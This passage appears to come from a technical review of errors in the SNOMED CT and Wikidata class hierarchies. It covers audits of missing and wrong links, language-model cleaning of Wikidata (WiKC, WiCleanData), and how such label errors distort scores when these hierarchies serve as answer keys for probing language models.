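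HiT's advantage on broader ancestors comes partly from the part of its score that favors broad concepts. Dilworth and colleagues also tested 167 queries made from terms that SNOMED CT added between 2014 and 2017, with HiT retrained on the 2014 edition so that it couldn't have seen the answers. For ancestors up to four steps above the parent, HiT's mean reciprocal rank (1 for first place, ½ for second and so on) was 0.54. When it ranked concepts by distance alone, this fell to 0.27, about the same as SapBERT's 0.26. Its average rank was still far better than SapBERT's, at 60 compared with 2,898, so retraining had done more than strengthen the preference for broad concepts.

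OnT is the method most relevant to concepts with several parents. It extends HiT by also training on logical definitions, and pulls a combination such as "C and D" toward both C and D. Overall, it did about as well as HiT. The test may not reveal any benefit, because when a term has several correct parents, the score depends only on the one ranked highest. In a smaller set of disease terms, 29% had more than one correct parent, but a method that found only one line of ancestry could still get a perfect score.

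All of these encoders are small. Dawes and colleagues and Sakata and colleagues recently probed larger models, but they used other hierarchies, so their results don't show whether a large model's hidden states represent the several parents of a SNOMED CT concept.

### Missing and wrong links

The SNOMED CT hierarchy, which serves as the answer key, has errors. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, collected 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in six earlier audits. Of these, 368 had been fixed in the September 2023 US edition. They also collected 67 confirmed wrong links, of which 48 remained. One of these put "closed injury of head" under "closed wound of head", although an injury needn't involve a wound.

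The audits used software to flag suspicious pairs and had experts review a sample. In one audit, the software flagged 3,228 pairs, and experts confirmed 89 of 100 sampled pairs as missing links. In the audit by Abeysinghe and colleagues, the software flagged 982 pairs, and experts confirmed 118 of 150, or 79%. These rates apply only to flagged pairs and don't measure the share of all links that are wrong. If 89% of the 3,228 pairs were real omissions, the first audit alone would have found about 2,900 missing links. That is equal to 0.7% of the 420,193 direct links in the dataset of He and colleagues, but no audit finds every omission.

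Many of the omissions come from primitive concepts. "Neoplasm of peripheral nerves of abdomen" was primitive in the March 2020 edition, so the reasoner couldn't place the malignant form under it. By March 2021 its definition was complete and the link had appeared.

He and colleagues count a pair as false if SNOMED CT doesn't link it, directly or indirectly, so a missing link can make a correct answer count as an error. Random false pairs will rarely include a true pair whose link is missing, but sibling pairs might. In the 2020 edition, the malignant tumor and its true parent were siblings. If one concept in 100 had a true parent among the ten labeled false, a perfect model would accept 101 pairs for every 100 marked correct, and its precision would fall from 100% to 99%. That is too little to change the comparison with WordNet.

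A missing link can matter more when it affects many cases. In the 2023 edition, "osteoarthritis of knee" was not under "arthritis of knee". When Hao and colleagues searched a database of about seven million American patients for arthritis of the knee, they found 47,552 people, compared with 660,907 once the link was restored. A probe for arthritis of the knee trained on the official labels would have learned to classify osteoarthritis, the most common kind, as a negative example.

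Most of these audits used names to find omissions, for example by checking whether one concept's name contains the words of another's. The high confirmation rates are further evidence that a concept's name in SNOMED CT is a clue to its parents. Because the audits searched by name, the known omissions are mostly between concepts with similar names, and each correction makes the hierarchy follow the wording more closely. Auditors are less likely to notice a missing link between concepts whose names have nothing in common, and a probe that controls for name cues has to rely on those pairs.

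## Wikidata classes: errors in the hierarchy and what they do to a probe

Anyone can edit Wikidata, and it has no program like SNOMED CT's reasoner to work out what follows from an edit. Researchers have found millions of contradictions in Wikidata's class hierarchy. A probe trained or tested on these classes therefore relies on some wrong labels, and how this affects its results depends on the kinds of errors in those labels.

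### Instances and subclasses

Wikidata has an item for everything it describes, whether a person, a city or a category. "Instance of" links a thing to its class, as in "Earth is an instance of terrestrial planet". "Subclass of" links a narrower class to a broader one, as in "terrestrial planet is a subclass of planet". Wikidata's *subclass of (P279)* defines this relation to mean that every instance of the narrower class is also an instance of the broader one, so Earth is a planet too. The same page warns editors not to confuse the two relations.

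"Instance of" and "subclass of" are easy to confuse because English uses "is a" for both. Cecil the lion is an instance of lion, and lion is a subclass of animal, so Cecil is an animal. But lion is an instance of species, because it is one particular species. If an editor made lion a subclass of species, the hierarchy would imply that Cecil is a species.

An edit can also cause a contradiction through links that the editor never sees. Wikidata originally listed Guarani, a South American language, as an instance of language. An editor then made it a subclass of "indigenous language of the Americas", which is an indirect subclass of language. This made Guarani both a single language and a class of languages. *Evidence of large-scale conceptual disarray in multi-level taxonomies in Wikidata* (Dadalto, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) traces this case to a single revision.

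WordNet once had the same problem because it had no separate relation for instances. *Conceptual Analysis of Lexical Taxonomies* (2001) found Macao and Palestine listed beside "trust territory", which is a kind of territory.

### How common the errors are

In *A Study of the Quality of Wikidata* (2021), Shenoy, Ilievski and colleagues compared 311 weekly copies of the database, the earliest from 2014, and collected the statements that editors had permanently removed. These included about 935,000 "subclass of" statements. Editors had replaced 444,000 of these with "instance of" statements. For example, Chemical Markup Language changed from a subclass of markup language to an instance of it. Another 44,000 statements changed from "instance of" to "subclass of". Shenoy and colleagues interpret most of the switches as corrections, so the count measures how often editors found the wrong relation,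 but not how often it remains.

Dadalto's team looked for errors that were still present in data from September 2020. They found 2,035,434 cases of an item being both an instance and a direct or indirect subclass of the same class, as Guarani was. Genes and proteins accounted for 85% of them. Many arose because nobody had considered whether the items were individuals or classes when importing biological databases in bulk.

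*Class Order Disorder in Wikidata and First Fixes* (Patel-Schneider and Doğan, 2024) examines contradictions in the order of Wikidata classes. A first-order class, such as lion, contains individuals, while a second-order class, such as species, contains first-order classes. No class with members can have both orders, but about 98% of the 2.4 million second-order classes in the data also counted as first-order. Even "human" did not meet the definition of a first-order class, partly because several people were listed as instances of themselves.

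A few wrong statements can cause many of these contradictions. Patel-Schneider and Doğan found 113 items that were wrongly listed as instances of themselves, and these alone prevented 1,171 classes from having a consistent order. After they fixed these loops and some related errors, the number of classes that appeared to have an order of five or more fell from 1,657 to 1,065. But the number of third-order classes that also counted as second-order rose from 3,159 to 3,446, even though some of the repairs were aimed at that conflict. Other people were editing Wikidata at the same time, so neither change was due to the repairs alone.

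*Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (Zhao and Takeda, 2025) reports the highest error rates. Zhao and Takeda sampled items from six fields and judged at least 40% of the items structurally wrong in most fields. The share was between 80% and nearly 100% in fields such as genetics and geography. Only 43,065 of 4.9 million classes met their definition of a clean class, which has exactly one parent, has instances of its own, and is not an instance of another substantive class.

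Zhao and Takeda acknowledge that this definition is very strict. Most Wikidata classes have no instances, and a second parent is often deliberate. For example, *A Multi-Axial Mindset for Ontology Design* (Doğan and Patel-Schneider, 2025) describes how Wikidata divides vehicles both by whether they carry people and by whether they travel on land, on water, in the air or in space. Zhao and Takeda therefore prefer to call an unusual classification a risk rather than an error.

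None of these rates measures the share of wrong labels in a probe's test set. The human gene TP53, for instance, is both an instance and an indirect subclass of gene. This is a contradiction, but the label is still correct if the probe is tested on whether TP53 is a gene. The contradiction matters if the test measures depth or separates individuals from classes, or if a wrong link gives an item ancestors it shouldn't have.

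### From a mayor to an artificial entity

Dadalto's team followed one such chain upward from Frank Hilker, a mayor:

| Link | Relation in Wikidata | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|
| Frank Hilker → mayor | instance of | Yes |
| mayor → public office | subclass of | No, mayor is one particular office and so an instance |
| public office → position | subclass of | Yes |
| position → artificial entity | subclass of, directly or through other classes | Yes, if positions count as things people create |

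By the rule for subclasses, Hilker is a public office, a position and an artificial entity. The only wrong link is from mayor to public office. If mayor were an instance of public office, inheritance would stop at mayor, and Hilker would just be a mayor. This error affects few people, because Wikidata normally uses a separate property, "position held", to record that someone is a mayor.

An error above a more widely used class affects more items. In March 2024, Wikidata listed city as a subclass of spatial entity, spatial entity as a subclass of geometric object, and geometric object as a subclass of mathematical object. The hierarchy therefore classified every city, including Paris, as a mathematical object. Each link sounds plausible on its own, since cities occupy space, geometry describes space, and geometry is part of mathematics.

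### Cleaning the hierarchy with language models

*Refining Wikidata Taxonomy using Large Language Models* (Peng, Bonald and Alam, 2024) uses this chain as an example of what the team wanted to repair. They started with 4.1 million classes and 4.8 million links. Before using a language model, they applied fixed rules that removed classes without a name or without instances, bypassed classes without a description, and broke loops. They also removed scholarly articles, which make up a large share of Wikidata's items. These steps left about 40,000 classes and 53,000 links.

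They then gave Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, the names and descriptions of the two classes at each link and asked whether one was a subclass of the other, a superclass, equivalent, irrelevant or none of these. Peng's team generally cut links judged irrelevant, unless that would disconnect a large part of the hierarchy, and merged classes judged equivalent. Finally, they removed classes with at most one instance and most classes without a Wikipedia page. The resulting hierarchy, WiKC, has about 17,000 classes and 20,000 links, and Paris is no longer a mathematical object in it.

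WiKC keeps only 0.4% of the original classes. Most of the others had no instances, so a probe could not have used them. But the final step also removed real classes because they were obscure. Classes with a Wikipedia page probably appear more often in training text, so a probe might score higher on WiKC for that reason, even if every discarded label was correct.

A newer version, *WiCleanData* (Peng, Jeanmougin and Bonald, 2026), covers more classes and uses three models instead of relying on a single one. It reduced Wikidata's 4.2 million classes, as of May 2026, to 35,000. For each link, it asked the models whether class A is a subclass of class B and whether B is a subclass of A, and took the majority answer. If both answers are yes, the classes are equivalent, and if both are no, the link is irrelevant. One link it removed made "video work" a subclass of "video recording", which Wikidata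 defines as a technique, and because of that link every film had been classed as a kind of condition.

Checking one link at a time can't catch every error of this kind. In *WiCleanData*, the models correctly accepted book as a subclass of communications media, but links further up still make a book a kind of state. The repair cut the average number of paths from an item to the root from 75 to 5, but many items still have several.

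### How a cleaned answer key can favor language models

Removing the links that a language model rejects works like a knowledge filter, except that it changes the answer key instead of the list of test items. Suppose a hierarchy has 1,000 links, all correct, and the cleaning model wrongly rejects 200 of them because it doesn't know the terms. A probe of a similar model finds the right parent for 95% of the accepted links and 40% of the rejected ones. Its score on the original hierarchy is

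0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84

The score on the cleaned hierarchy is 0.95, up 11 points, although the cleaning removed no errors. The cleaning model may also keep a wrong link if language models share a misconception, and a probe that finds the same misconception will then be scored as correct.

This bias is probably strongest when the cleaning model and the probed model are closely related. *WiCleanData* used Mistral-Small-24B, Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B for cleaning. Sakata and colleagues probed two smaller Qwen3 models, and Park and colleagues used an earlier Gemma. Voting among three model families reduces the effect of any one model's mistakes, but not of mistakes that all three learned from similar text.

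The evaluation of WiKC has a related weakness. Peng's team used Mixtral again, this time to judge statements such as "Paris is a city or town". It accepted more statements based on WiKC than on the original hierarchy, but the higher score could partly reflect agreement with its own earlier decisions. Human judgments on a random sample of accepted and rejected links would be a better test.

### What random errors do to a score

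Errors in the labels lower a probe's measured accuracy even if the probe is right. Suppose there are k classes, the probe is right with probability a, and a share e of the test labels is wrong at random. The probe can agree with a label in two ways. Either both are right, which has a probability of a(1 − e), or both are wrong in the same way. If wrong answers and wrong labels are spread evenly over the other k − 1 classes, the probability of that coincidence is (1 − a)e/(k − 1). So

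measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e/(k − 1)

With a = 0.9, e = 0.1 and k = 10, this is 0.81 + 0.001, or about 0.81. A probe with 90% accuracy appears to be wrong almost twice as often as it really is.

Errors of this kind multiply the difference in accuracy between two probes by 1 − ke/(k − 1), which is 0.89 in the example, but don't change which probe scores higher. A true difference of 10 points would appear as about 9.

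If a researcher knows e, they can solve the equation for a, the true accuracy. They could estimate e by checking a sample of labels by hand. If 20 out of 200 are wrong, the estimate is 10%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. For a measured accuracy of 0.81, the true accuracy would then be between about 0.86 and 0.94.

The formula assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, but editors and probes probably both confuse siblings more often than distant classes. If every wrong answer and every wrong label is the same sibling, the chance of a coincidence rises from 0.001 to 0.01, and measured accuracy is 0.82. The correction therefore depends relatively little on this assumption when both error rates are low.

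Random errors in the training labels can do even less harm. Suppose the vectors of two equally large classes average 1 and −1 along some direction, and 10% of the labels in each class are switched. The items labeled as the first class then average 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, and the others average −0.8. The midpoint is still 0, so a probe that divides the items there will classify them as before. With few training items, chance could still shift the averages.

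### When a whole branch is wrong

The links that classify Paris as a mathematical object mislabel all cities in the same way, so a probe can learn the mistake.

Suppose a test of "mathematical object" has 2,000 items. Of these, 900 are true mathematical objects, 100 are cities with the same label, and 1,000 are foods and animals with the label "other". In a simplified model, the mathematical objects have the vector (1, 0), the cities (0, 1), and the foods and animals (0, 0). Here are two possible probes:

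| Probe | Items it calls mathematical | Agreement with Wikidata | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x > 0.5 | mathematical objects | 95% | 100% |
| x + y > 0.5 | mathematical objects and cities | 100% | 95% |

Training on Wikidata's labels will favor the probe that is wrong about cities. Testing it on held-out cities won't expose the problem, because they have the same wrong label. The formula for random errors can't correct the score either, because it assumes no probe can agree with more than 95% of the labels, and this one agrees with all of them.

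The error also affects editing. Adding the probe's direction, (1, 1), to the hidden state of "bread" makes it more like both a city and a mathematical object. If the edit then fails to make the model call bread a mathematical object, a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't use its representation of mathematics, when in fact the labels caused the failure.

Right angles between parents and children would not reveal the wrong link either. Nested word lists can produce right angles whatever the words mean, as in the exchange over nonsense categories, and a wrong link that puts cities under mathematical objects nests one list inside the other just as a correct link does.

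Holding out whole branches is a better check. If all the cities are in the test set, the probe learns to recognize mathematical objects from the true examples, and its output then differs from Wikidata's label for every city. Its accuracy is near zero on cities and high on the other branches, whereas random errors would lower it by a similar amount everywhere. An average across branches would hide this pattern, so the researcher should report each branch separately. A low score on one branch could also mean that the model hasn't learned the terms in that branch, so someone still has to check the Wikidata links above it.

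In *Disjointness Violations in Wikidata*, Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2024) looked for classes placed under two categories that should have no members in common, such as "abstract entity" and "concrete object". Every subclass inherits the conflict, so they counted only the highest class where each conflict appears. They found 14,480 such classes. Of these, 10,656 came from one mistake, in which editors had used "gene" for both an abstract sequence of bases and the physical molecule.

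Doğan and Patel-Schneider expected that removing gene from the abstract entities would resolve all 10,656 conflicts, but they had not yet made that repair. A probe for "abstract entity" trained on Wikidata classes from before the repair would learn from thousands of genes and could become a good detector of gene names.

Some links are right for most members of a class but wrong for a recognizable minority. Wikidata listed lake as a subclass of natural object, which made artificial lakes both natural and artificial. A model that represents reservoirs as artificial would lose points on a test of natural objects. If a probe's mistakes cluster on such exceptions, the researcher should suspect an error in the hierarchy before suspecting one in the model.

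### How researchers build tests from Wikidata

Sakata and colleagues largely avoided these errors for people and organizations because they used Wikidata only to confirm that GPT-5's candidates exist. This also let them avoid artificial category names such as "award, award nominees, award recipients or award ceremony", which editors needed because Wikidata lets them declare classes mutually exclusive only as parts of a larger class.

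So the high scores for people and organizations are not evidence that models represent Wikidata's own hierarchy. The existence check also doesn't confirm that an item is in the right category. It can show that Babe Ruth was a real person, but not that he belongs under "baseball player". If GPT-5 proposes examples that fit a category unusually well, or makes the same mistake as the probed model, the test has the same bias as a hierarchy that a language model has cleaned.

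Using Wikidata's links directly would not have produced the chain from Babe Ruth to athlete anyway. Doğan and Patel-Schneider (2025) explain that every person in Wikidata is supposed to be an instance of "human" and of no narrower class. Occupations are recorded in a separate property. Wikidata has a class for plumbers, but it can't infer that a human whose occupation is plumber belongs to that class.

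A researcher therefore has to combine the occupation property with the links between occupations. Peng and colleagues did this when they collected items to evaluate WiKC, accepting either an "instance of" link or an occupation. They also limited each class to 1,000 items because "person" alone could have supplied 2.6 million. Without such a limit, a probe could score well just by recognizing people.

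### Comparing raw and cleaned classes

None of these studies trained the same probe on raw and cleaned Wikidata classes to see how much the errors matter. Peng and colleagues compared the two versions in *WiCleanData* on other tasks, such as classifying and clustering items, with mixed results. For items that the database covered, clustering accuracy rose from 0.62 to 0.72 after cleaning, but two other measures of clustering fell, and classification accuracy hardly changed (0.56 and 0.55).

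Zhao and Takeda come closer, because they compared a language model's vectors with Wikidata's classes. They used a small sentence encoder to turn the name and description of each item and its parents into vectors. Their measure of inconsistency is

drift = (1 − cos(item, average of parents)) × log(n + 1)

where n is the number of parents. They flag an item if its drift is at least 0.60. The enzyme endoglycosylceramidase, whose parents are all classes of enzymes, scores 0.196. Nishi-Wakamatsu Station scores 1.482 because its ten parents range from "junction station" to "human settlement".

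The number of parents strongly affects this score. With natural logarithms, an item with ten parents reaches the threshold at a cosine distance of 0.25, while an item with two parents needs 0.55. An item with many correct parents can therefore look inconsistent.

The larger difficulty is that Zhao and Takeda treat a distant parent as a possible error in Wikidata, whereas a probing study would treat it as a possible failure of the model. A researcher can't tell from the distance alone which is at fault. If a researcher removed every distant parent and then tested whether the remaining parents were close, the model would certainly do well.

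A fair comparison of the raw and cleaned hierarchies needs labels that people have checked. A researcher could choose items and classes that appear in both hierarchies, train one probe on each set of labels, and test both probes against the checked labels. Using the same items would keep the removal of obscure classes from raising the score, and using the same number of classes would keep the task equally hard. If both probes did equally well, the errors in the raw labels would be mostly harmless for that test. If the probe trained on raw labels failed mainly on particular branches, it would probably have learned Wikidata's mistakes.
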